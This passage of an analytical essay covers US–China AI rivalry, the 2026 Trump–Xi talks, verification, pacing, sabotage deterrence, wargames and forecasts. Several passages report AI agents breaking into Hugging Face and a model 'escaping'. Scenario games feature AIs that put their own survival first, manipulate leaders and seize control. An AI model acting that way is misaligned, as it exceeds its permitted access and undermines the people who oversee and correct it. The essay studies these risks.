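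This is the best American example of a major government decision changed by people who worried about advanced AI, and they did it by joining the government. The decision they helped to bring about was meant to slow China, and they did not persuade the government to slow American developers. It also cost American chipmakers sales, so it can't have been simply a favour to industry. Under Trump, by contrast, supporters of looser regulation have used the race with China to justify their policy.

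Money and conviction are hard to separate in this history. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded both CSET and RAND, and placed fellows in government through another programme. It also gave OpenAI $30 million. Under its new name, it is the main funder of Transformer itself, as the article discloses. Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing to beat China, then started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He may have chosen these investments because he believed the argument in his essay. The article does describe some advocates as "true believers with legitimate concerns".

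Advocates who sincerely fear a Chinese lead can be wrong about China, whose government still seems more interested in using AI widely than in reaching superintelligence first. But they should become less worried if inspectors found that China was holding back, while an adviser who wants a contract would have no such reason to change the argument. A president who hears the same warning from both kinds of adviser can't easily tell them apart, and may take their agreement as independent confirmation.

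Some of the same people now hold office. Kupor spent more than a decade at the firm Marc Andreessen co-founded. In an essay against AI safety regulation, Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. Kupor may disagree with him about much of this, but he is unlikely to tell Trump that the race is an illusion.

### China's scientists and the Politburo

Chinese leaders hear from scientists at regular Politburo study sessions, where an expert lectures and Xi Jinping then speaks. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, lectured on AI in October 2018, as did Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University in April 2025. After Zheng's lecture, Xi spoke of unprecedented opportunities and risks, and called for systems to monitor AI, warn of danger and respond to emergencies. He also wanted China to concentrate on advanced chips and basic software.

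Few American scientists can expect such an audience. But Party officials choose the subject and the speaker, so a session may be held to explain a policy Xi has already settled on. The public record shows who spoke and summarises what Xi said, but it doesn't show what he thought beforehand, so we can't tell whether the lecture changed his mind.

The same problem arises with Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University who chairs the national expert committee on AI governance. The science ministry set up the committee in 2019, and that June the committee published eight principles, including that AI should be safe and controllable. Xi had already told the Politburo in 2018 that AI should be safe, reliable and controllable, so the experts may have been following him.

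Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist who won the Turing Award, his field's highest honour, has unusual standing. Xi exchanged letters with him in June 2024 and praised his teaching and research. In March 2024, Yao and Xue had joined Western scientists in Beijing in signing a statement on red lines for AI, including systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval and systems that seek power. Six months later, the government's AI safety framework listed AI that copies itself and seeks power among possible future dangers.

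The overlap makes it plausible that these scientists influenced the framework, or that its drafters knew their work, but doesn't prove it, because researchers in many countries were discussing the same dangers by then. There is also no sign that the statement affected how fast Chinese companies trained their models. Zeng Yi's argument for putting safety first appeared nine months before the warning in Qiushi, but no public record connects the two.

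China has no single testing body like CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in Paris in February 2025, is a network of universities, laboratories and state research institutes that gives foreign safety institutes a Chinese counterpart. Yao and Xue are among the scholars behind it. Its members can test models and advise ministries, but the association has no known power to stop a release. It may matter most as a way for technical ideas from abroad to reach people whom Chinese officials trust.

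Executives have access in China too. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, spoke at a meeting with Premier Li Qiang in January 2025 and attended Xi's meeting with business leaders the next month. A government eager to catch up has obvious reasons to listen to him, because he can offer it a better model and the scientists who ask for caution, despite their prestige, can't.

### Would anyone know if advice had worked?

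In September 2026 the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton briefed Congress. The same month 22 researchers published a paper about the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Outsiders can't trace any effect on American policy to the briefing or the paper. Trump continued to dismiss the larger danger, and no public account of the Accord or the task force credits Hinton or the paper.

Trump acted within weeks of these warnings, and the Associated Press notes that he made a series of policy changes after the Anthropic researcher resigned. But Amodei's essay and news of another escape by an OpenAI model came out in the same month, so the timing doesn't show which of these events influenced him. The text of the Accord is more informative, because it appears to respond to the Hugging Face attack but contains nothing specifically about AI that builds better AI.

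Historians can be more confident about Nixon's decision on toxins, for which they have about as much evidence as one can hope for. They know of Laird's compromise, which the government might otherwise have adopted. They also know that Meselson's case against it reached the right person, and that Kissinger later explained to Meselson why the decision changed.

Under Trump, the closest case is the ceremony he cancelled in May after Sacks reportedly called him. The account relies partly on anonymous sources, who disagree about why he cancelled, and Sacks's advice was to go faster. To pass an equally demanding test, scientific advice would have to persuade Trump to accept a disadvantage he had previously refused, for a reason that came from the scientists.

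The science council's report could provide such a test. Suppose the council concluded that companies can't reliably control their most capable agents, and Trump then asked Congress to require checks before companies use those agents in their own research. That would be a clear change of position, and people could compare his reasons with the council's. If the council mainly warns about hacking, people will learn little from his agreement, because he had acted on that danger before he asked for the report.

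## The US–China AI talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI became one of their main subjects. They agreed to exchange views on its risks and to warn each other about serious incidents. But by early December, neither government had accepted any limit on how fast its developers may build frontier AI, or publicly asked the other to accept one.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

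In early September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Few officials have said so plainly that they think winning would be decisive. Less than two weeks later, Bessent was discussing a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that he wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers. He apparently believed both that the United States had to win and that AI could cause trouble neither country wanted.

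Trump expected less from the talks. On 24 September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, he said that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same way (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). The visit produced two modest agreements on AI, one to hold a dialogue on its risks and benefits, with another exchange no later than November, and one to create a channel for reporting incidents. The American and Chinese texts, which appear together in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, meaning AI in general, while China called it the AI Dialogue.

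Bessent described his plans for the dialogue on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share good methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. A week later, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

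Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two governments' accounts of that meeting differ much more than their September texts.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Bessent: no major military operation without a human involved | Xi: AI must always remain under human control, with no mention of military limits |
| Safety rules | Trump: the two presidents will "do some joint guardrails" | Closer coordination against AI's safety risks, with no particular mechanism |
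| Form | Remarks to reporters on 20 November | Written summary by the foreign ministry |

Bessent told CNBC about the military agreement the day after the meeting, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appears in no written statement. China's version comes from Global Times (2026) and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The latter adds that, according to the ministry, Trump himself called for cooperation on "super intelligence". The two accounts are compatible, since human control of all AI would include weapons, but China hasn't publicly confirmed the specific promise that Bessent announced.

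Trump's remark about guardrails was a change from September. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes him as saying that the problem with super intelligence is that "it may be too super". He gave no details or date for the guardrails. At the same briefing he repeated that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). He had rejected global rules the day before. That is compatible with joint guardrails if he wants a private bargain with Xi and no rules that other countries help to write. In his Fox News interview he also ruled out regulation "if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

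Nothing in these accounts suggests that scientists changed his mind. KJZZ mentions that a growing number of technology outages in the United States put more immediate pressure on him and led him to replace the national cyber director.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. By early December, the two governments had announced no further agreement on AI, although their armed forces were still talking about how to avoid accidents. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a memorandum on avoiding accidents is progressing slowly, partly because American officials disagree among themselves.

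### What the agreements cost

The incident channel could be useful and would take little to set up. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the American government. A quick warning could prevent a dangerous response. But the American government could not send one until it knew the agents were American, and OpenAI needed more than a week to work out that its own agents were probably responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. The government sending the warning would also have to admit an embarrassing failure to its main rival.

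A rule on military decisions could require a greater sacrifice, because armies want AI partly to act faster than their enemies. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army hopes to gain this advantage, and the Pentagon's April targeting doctrine describes systems that start actions while people monitor them. Whether either army has to change its plans depends on what counts as human involvement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. The new understanding covers more operations than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden, which was that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes.

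Neither agreement slows the development of frontier AI. Bessent said that the rule on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)), and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. The talks therefore show that both leaders will take precautions that require almost no sacrifice, which is some evidence against total indifference to risk, but leave open whether either would slow AI development to reduce it.

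### What inspectors could check

More ambitious proposals come from outside the two governments. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for periods of rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. It also cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

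Some limits would be much easier to verify than others. Large data centres use a lot of electricity and give off heat, so satellites and power records can help find them. A few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, which would help inspectors count them. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of a model while it trains. The developer would later tell inspectors how it had trained the model, and the inspectors would repeat short stretches of the training to check that the results matched the snapshots. They would also track chips so that nobody could train a secret model on undeclared ones.

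This method suits a single huge training run better than automated research, in which thousands of agents write code and run small experiments. An agent that improves a customer's software looks much like one that improves the next model, and a company may run both in the same building. Inspectors might have to read internal records, which would expose trade secrets to a rival state. They would also struggle to detect a better algorithm, which can raise capability without new chips.

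A limit on the total number of chips would be easier to check but harder to agree on. A freeze at present levels would preserve America's large advantage, and China would have much the same reason to refuse it as Stalin had to refuse the Baruch Plan. Equal ceilings would remove that advantage, so Washington would be very unlikely to accept them. A temporary limit on the largest training runs avoids some of this difficulty, but only while such runs remain the main source of progress. Promises alone are unlikely to be enough, because both countries want frontier AI. When the United States signed a biological weapons treaty without inspectors, it had already given up those weapons.

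### Could the United States afford to slow down alone?

Without an agreement, the drawbacks of pacing depend on how far ahead the United States is. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps between four and fourteen months. Amodei's figure of six to twelve months and Trump's of a year fall within that range. These figures come mostly from comparing released models, so they may not account for better unreleased ones. The gap can also be smaller for some skills than for others, as Moonshot's results on hacking tests suggest.

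Suppose both countries have been advancing at the same rate, with China seven months behind. If American developers stopped completely, China would draw level in seven months. If they worked at half speed, it would take 14 months. That would be enough time for much of the extra safety work Amodei wants, but it would use up the whole lead.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that this way of counting overstates how much the US would lose by pacing. He takes the safety case for pacing as given and examines whether it would hurt American security. He would hold research and development below full speed, for instance by limiting the computing power companies use for it, while they continue to sell and use AI. He thinks the most important American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China.

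Other estimates are broadly similar. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that the United States had 77 percent of the total and China 12 percent, a ratio of about six to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the ratio at ten to one in late 2025.

Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of a comparable Chinese one. More computing power allows more experiments and more AI researchers, but the researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work, so research might go only about 1.9 times as fast when both developers have equally capable AI. That is close to the square root of 3.5. If research speed also follows the square root of computing power at other ratios, an American company that let its lead disappear could then keep pace with its Chinese counterpart using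 29 percent of its own computing power. If it instead used twice as much as its counterpart, it could do research about 1.4 times as fast and have 43 percent of its computing power left for safety and security.

He also considers how much AI each country could use. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and spends half of it on research. If the United States has nine units and also spends half a unit on research, it has 8.5 left to China's 0.5, or 17 times as much. It could then run far more AI workers in its economy and armed forces, even if its models were no better.

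The figure of 17 assumes that the whole United States does only as much research as China. If five American developers each matched China's half unit, the ratio would still be 13. But if those five shared the nine units equally, each would need 28 percent of its computing power to match a united Chinese project.

Parrack lists pooling as an objection to his argument, and it is a serious one. If China combined four developers of the size he compares, the project would have slightly more computing power than a leading American company. The American government could respond by combining its own companies, but it would have to overcome their rivalry and antitrust law. Combining them would also look to China like the start of a bid for dominance.

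Another objection is that export controls might fail while the United States was moving slowly. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that the Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies in about six months. The companies may not have bought all of them, since Bessent says there have been few orders for Nvidia's H200. Still, a government that relies on its lead in chips to make pacing safe has to stop selling the chips that give it that lead.

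The United States might also lose its lead by accident. If Chinese developers did not release their best models, American officials might learn too late that China had taken the lead. They could reduce this danger by slowing down in stages and speeding up again if the measured gap became too small, but this would require better measurements than they have.

Parrack gives two reasons why pacing might be a smaller setback than it looks when measured in months. First, OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to pauses and a cancelled release, so a steadier pace might have been nearly as fast. Second, a lead is worth little if China can steal the models, and companies could use the extra time to protect them. The second reason is stronger, because the first assumes that slower work would have prevented the accidents behind those delays. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so a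 slower American frontier would probably give them less to copy.

His case is convincing for a government that wants to stay ahead, but much weaker for one that expects a decisive strategic advantage. If a better system can defeat any number of worse ones, having nine times as many AI workers does little to make up for being second. Aschenbrenner takes roughly this view in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*.

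Anthropic argues that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed if the United States defends its advantage in computing power. China may bargain more seriously if it can't win a race. But the chip restrictions that protect this advantage anger Beijing, whose foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the November chip rule, and they could convince it that Washington wants a permanent advantage more than safety.

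### Stopping a rival by sabotage

If the two governments can't agree on limits, each could try to stop the other by force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their version of this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that bids aggressively for sole control of superintelligence, so that no state can count on succeeding. Sabotage could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, escalate to open attacks on power or cooling, and end with missile strikes on data centres. To make this standoff more stable, they suggest explaining the steps to rivals in advance, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections.

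*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides the theory into three steps. China must expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, it must be willing to attack, and the United States must then back down. Each step is plausible, but deterrence fails if any one of them fails.

Nuclear retaliation can come after an enemy has acted, but sabotage has to come before the AI project succeeds. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that intelligence agencies could recognise the right moment. They can count chips and watch data centres, but may miss an improvement in algorithms or mistake ordinary work for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves imagine AI research running at ten times its normal speed. At that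 rate, the project would make 20 months' worth of ordinary progress while a rival spent two months confirming its suspicions.

Sabotage also seems unlikely to cause enough delay. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, so they can usually restart from the latest one. A cyberattack might therefore delay training by a few weeks, about as long as the delay Anthropic chose in November. China would have to keep attacking, and the Americans would improve their defences each time. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised similar doubts in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), arguing that computing can be spread over many sites and that an attack on a nuclear-armed state's territory could start a much larger war.

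The threat isn't equally strong in both directions. The United States has more data centres, so China would have to destroy many more of them to have the same effect. China has few advanced chips and couldn't easily replace them. But China is behind, so it has more reason to attack.

### Would a rival's response prevent a bid or hasten it?

A preventive attack would be the extreme form of this policy. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, RAND, 2025) says the decision depends on how large and threatening a shift in power leaders expect, whether they think an attack would prevent it, and whether they think they could bear the consequences. At present, Chinese leaders probably wouldn't find an attack attractive on any of these grounds. Most official Chinese writing treats AI as an economic tool, a strike would delay the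 United States for a limited time, and the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

American leaders once considered such an attack on China. In July 1963 President Kennedy's envoy in Moscow sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping the Chinese nuclear programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb a month later. A State Department study had concluded that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power very little and that a strike would only delay the programme. The United States held back even though its military advantage over China was far greater than either country's advantage over the other is now. But its leaders might have chosen differently if they had expected the bomb to make China dominant.

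Reassurance could help keep that fear small. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said that the United States was not pursuing "the strangulation of China" or regime change. This addresses the outcome the Communist Party would fear most from American supremacy. But he also insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region, and a later president with a much larger lead could abandon the policy.

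The prospect of attack makes a long, visible effort to gain a decisive advantage less attractive to a leader. A national project would take years, giving rivals time to find it, steal from it and prepare to sabotage it. But a leader who believed success was only months away might decide that it was safest to finish quickly and in secret, because waiting would give rivals more time to prepare. That would leave very little time for safety work.

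The discouraging effect is probably stronger for now. Seven months is a short lead for a country that would have to develop superintelligence, turn it into weapons and overcome a nuclear deterrent before its rival reacted. But this depends on leaders expecting progress to remain gradual. If they believed an intelligence explosion had begun and their rival hadn't noticed, the threat of sabotage would give them a reason to hurry.

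## Simulations, surveys and forecasts

No national leader has yet had to decide whether to race to superintelligence while their own advisers warned of catastrophe. Several research groups have run games in which other people play these leaders and advisers. The designers usually set in advance how near superintelligence is and how much it can do. The games are therefore better evidence of how beliefs lead to choices than of what real leaders believe.

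### Racing in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game that grew out of exercises at Oxford and Cambridge in 2017 and 2018. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play.

Four teams usually play, two as countries such as the United States and China and two as technology companies. Each turn, a team divides its research effort among branches of a "technology tree", which shows what it must discover before it can build something else. It can also take two other actions of any kind. All the teams commit to their choices before they know what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then works out the results, which raise or lower the teams' budgets and their military, diplomatic and cyber power.

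These rules make restraint difficult. A team that wants to slow down has to guess whether its rivals will do the same, as in a trust dilemma, and negotiating a treaty may take up one of its two actions. International agreements were still a recurring feature of the games, but Gruetzemacher et al. also list challenges to their robustness among the recurring themes. Races tended to destabilise the game, company interests often clashed with national ones, and unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of AI development.

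The lessons come from structured interviews with the three senior facilitators, who also helped to design the game. They are well placed to notice recurring patterns, but their recollections can't provide a reliable estimate of how often governments would race. The game also starts from conditions that resemble a race, and it is partly meant to make players aware of catastrophic risks. The format may also affect the results. Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios (*Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, 2025) that attempts to make the game much shorter than its usual four to five hours didn't work, and he and his colleagues find games around a table more instructive than games online.

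### Advising an American president

RAND's exercises are shorter and deal with a single government. Players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and have two hours to recommend a response to an AI crisis. Girven, who works on the programme, counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours in its first year or so, which works out at about 13 players a session. RAND has since run hundreds of simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

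The scenario closest to this question is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. The players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims it has already reached AGI and asks the government for help.

Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or obstruct China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues also found that players' views on the advantage of being first affected how seriously they considered measures that could help American developers but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Everyone had the same briefing, so their disagreement came largely from what they already believed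 about the advantage of being first and the dangers involved.

Players often made less dramatic proposals, such as investing in AI companies and relaxing energy regulations, and some wanted to give developers access to classified data. Players also wanted the government to be able to check quickly whether a company's claim to have AGI was true and whether the lead would last. A president without that ability might start a race because of an exaggerated claim.

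This is fairly good evidence that belief in the danger makes people more willing to bargain. But players only advised an imaginary president, and China's programme was scripted, so those who proposed an understanding never learned whether Beijing would accept it. They also gave up nothing real, whereas an actual president who held back would have to defend the decision to Congress, the armed forces and voters.

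Other exercises have put senior officials under pressure without making them choose between safety and a decisive strategic advantage. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), AI agents have already gone rogue, and players wanted faster technical analysis, sturdier infrastructure and a response plan prepared beforehand. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which 119 participants, some of them senior officials, faced a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), groups of fifteen to twenty senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members whose government had backed an AI model that criminals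 were now using for cyberattacks.

### AI 2027 and its exercises

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed story about how an intelligence explosion might happen. Its main author is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now heads the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain leads in AI. China, which is short of chips, gathers its best researchers into one national effort and steals one of OpenBrain's models. By autumn 2027, AI systems do most AI research. OpenBrain's staff then find worrying but inconclusive signs that their best model, Agent-4, has aims of its own, while China is only a couple of months behind.

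The story has two endings. In one, the company and the government apply quick fixes and keep using Agent-4, and its successors eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, they shut Agent-4 down and build systems that people can understand better. The government can accept this delay because it combines the computing power of several American companies, which widens the country's lead over China.

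In the first ending, the leaders can explain away the warning they receive, but they can't dismiss their rival. Their decision is closer to confidence than to knowingly risking extinction for supremacy. The second ending depends on a lead large enough to give them time to work on safety, and on leaders who choose to use it that way, as Aschenbrenner also hoped.

The AI Futures Project had run more than 30 games based on this future when it wrote its *About Us* page. Eight to fourteen people play for about four hours, and past players include AI company researchers, congressional staff and journalists. The game starts in a fictional April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any person and China has stolen it. In the game Steven Adler describes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, one player was the American president, another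 was a chief of staff, and one man represented everybody working on AI safety. Each half-hour round stood for a few months. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values, which resulted in an AI that would put its own survival before humanity's good.

Most games end with superintelligence. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few include a world war. Sometimes the governments barely react and the leading company gains most of the power, so a game can end in superintelligence without any state seeking a decisive advantage.

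The rules explain much of this. AI advances at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, the story on which the game is based, so players have little time, and China begins with the stolen model. *AI 2027* itself drew on more than a dozen earlier games, so any agreement between the story and the games is not independent confirmation of either.

#### Changing who believes the warnings

Two variants of the game come closer to an experiment. In the first, the American president is much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the designers expect a real one to be, and leads an international agreement to pause development. When one group played this version, people easily kept control. In the second, China's leaders are the worried and competent ones, and they consider both a catastrophe and American dominance unacceptable. The American government and companies behave as the players would expect.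 In the only game of this version with an available account, the AIs won easily.

The difference came from what each country had to bargain with. In the first game, the American president proposed a pause, giving up a race that the United States would probably have won, so China was glad to accept a share of the benefits. China couldn't even get Brazil to support its counterproposal, because Brazil was afraid to oppose the United States. In the second game, the Chinese leaders had nothing comparable to offer an American government that was ahead and unworried.

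One game of each version is weak evidence. Kokotajlo thought that China could have been bolder, and the second game started only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy. But America's advantage in computing power makes the result somewhat plausible. If it is right, a change of mind in Washington would do more to prevent a race than the same change in Beijing.

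The AI systems in the second game were also very persuasive. Every important person came to rely on AI advisers, and the systems exploited quarrels between people to advance their own goals. Real systems may be less persuasive, but future leaders could face a problem that Truman and Nixon did not. They might ask for advice about whether an AI is safe and get part of the answer, directly or indirectly, from that AI.

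*AI 2027* has at least reached someone close to the decision, Vice President Vance, who read it according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In September 2026 he was still describing AI as an arms race with China. In July the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. The group has also written a version of its story in which OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it, which would leave a president with three companies to restrain at once. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explains that such a close race now looks more realistic than one dominant company.

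### What the public and the experts want

Most Americans say they would accept slower AI development in exchange for safety. In the spring of 2025, Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults for *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9 percent preferred to go as fast as possible with fewer rules. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults that autumn. Sixty-four percent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it, while 5 percent favoured fast development without regulation.

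The Institute campaigns against superintelligence, which may have influenced its choice of questions. Gallup's results point the same way, though, and its partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen American competitiveness in technology. Both results are limited because people weren't choosing between safety and Chinese dominance. Someone can sincerely want strict rules and still vote against a president who seems to be losing to China.

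Chinese opinion on slowing down AI is much harder to judge. When Ipsos surveyed 32 countries in 2024, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. But people who like AI products may still fear superintelligence, and the Chinese sample was more urban, educated and affluent than the country as a whole. The Party doesn't face competitive elections in any case, though its recent caution about jobs suggests that it worries about public anger.

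Experts are more divided than the public letters from scientists might suggest. Roussel and colleagues took their estimate of risk from a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, which also asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower pace, 27 percent the current one and 38 percent a faster one. A leader who wants to go fast can therefore find qualified people who agree, as Truman could with Teller and Lawrence. The survey is now old, however, and predates any break-ins to computer systems by AI agents.

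No known survey has asked the senior American and Chinese leaders who would make the decision questions such as how likely they think loss of control is, or how large a risk they would accept to avoid second place. They might not answer honestly if asked. Surveys of other people can suggest how much political trouble a decision would cause, but not what these leaders themselves value.

### Forecasts that somebody could check

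Forecasters write more about when AGI will arrive than about what governments will do. The AI Futures Project is a partial exception. It thought that major government intervention was unlikely before a company automated the work of a research engineer, and that no AI company was likely to be secure enough to keep China out in the near future. It expected that major governments would consider extreme measures after the point where its game begins.

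These forecasts are hard to score because they lack probabilities and exact terms. For instance, someone who counts the June 2026 order against Anthropic as major intervention also has to decide whether that month's coding agents could already do a research engineer's job.

The same difficulty arises with a state-led AGI project. A loose definition might include the Genesis Mission, in which case such a project already began in November 2025. A useful forecasting question would be whether a government will, by a given date, fund and direct a project whose official aim is to build AGI. Neither the Genesis Mission nor a Chinese state fund's investment in DeepSeek would count. Even this definition would miss a government that left the work to private companies but stopped them from slowing down.

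A forecast about a US–China agreement needs equal care, because the two countries have already agreed to warn each other about incidents. Forecasters would learn about pacing only by asking whether both governments will sign a legally binding agreement that limits the training or use of frontier AI and lets each check the other's compliance. Such an agreement could be very unlikely even if some agreement on AI is likely.

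### Putting the factors together

Forecasts of single events also don't show whether leaders knew what they were risking. One way to estimate the chance of a knowing attempt is to divide it into steps. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that a country's leaders come to think superintelligence would be decisive. If they do, there is a 50 percent chance that they think their country could get it first and use it to dominate. If they also think that and find a serious warning of catastrophe credible, there is a 50 percent chance that they go ahead anyway. The chance of a knowing attempt is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15 percent. These numbers and the ones that follow are illustrative.

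Each later probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, because the steps are connected. Leaders who think superintelligence would give a decisive advantage also fear a rival's victory more, which makes them more willing to take risks. Multiplying the overall probability that leaders are reckless by the overall probability that they believe in superintelligence would ignore this connection and give the wrong answer.

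The next table changes one probability at a time and leaves the other two as they were.

| Step | Plausible range | Chance of a knowing attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders think the prize decisive | 30 to 80 percent | 7.5 to 20 percent |
| They think it attainable | 20 to 70 percent | 6 to 21 percent |
| They go ahead despite the warning | 10 to 90 percent | 3 to 27 percent |

The last step matters most because its probability has the widest range. Compton's refusal to risk ending mankind belongs near the bottom, and the "Better dead than Red" officials imagined by Hendrycks and colleagues belong near the top. There is no good record of a leader who faced this choice about AI, so a narrower range would be hard to defend. The exercises based on *AI 2027* come close to setting the first two probabilities at 100 percent. Doing so raises the chance of a knowing attempt from 15 percent to 50 percent,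 which helps explain why such exercises can look more alarming than reality.

The 15 percent is for one country. If the United States and China each had that chance independently, the chance that at least one would make an attempt would be about 28 percent. Their decisions aren't independent, since the same scientific news would reach both, and an attempt by one could provoke the other.

Trusted scientific advice has a less obvious effect. The calculation so far assumes that leaders believe the warning, but Trump, for one, doesn't. Suppose instead that leaders who want a decisive strategic advantage and think they can get it have only a 40 percent chance of believing the warning, and that those who don't believe it go ahead 90 percent of the time. Advisers they trust might raise the chance of belief to 80 percent. They might also persuade more of the believers to stop, reducing the share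 who go ahead from 50 percent to 25 percent.

| Situation | Knowing attempt | Attempt in disbelief | Any attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders distrust the scientists | 6 percent | 16 percent | 22 percent |
| They trust them about the danger | 12 percent | 5 percent | 17 percent |
| They are also more willing to stop | 6 percent | 5 percent | 11 percent |

In the second row, better advice doubles the chance that leaders pursue a decisive advantage fully aware of the risk, but lowers the chance that they pursue one at all. Of the leaders who would have gone ahead unaware of the risk, some now stop and others go ahead knowing about it.

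Advice can also change what leaders think of the prize. Suppose advisers convinced them, as Fearon might, that nuclear forces would survive even very advanced AI. If that halved the chance that they thought dominance attainable, every figure in the table would halve too. But a scientist who persuades a sceptical president that superintelligence could escape all human control also tells him how powerful it could be. Suppose this raised the chance that he thought the prize decisive from 60 to 90 percent. If he trusted the scientists about the danger but was no more willing to stop, the chance of any attempt would be 26 percent, higher than if he had never listened to them. If he was also more willing to stop, it would be 17 percent.
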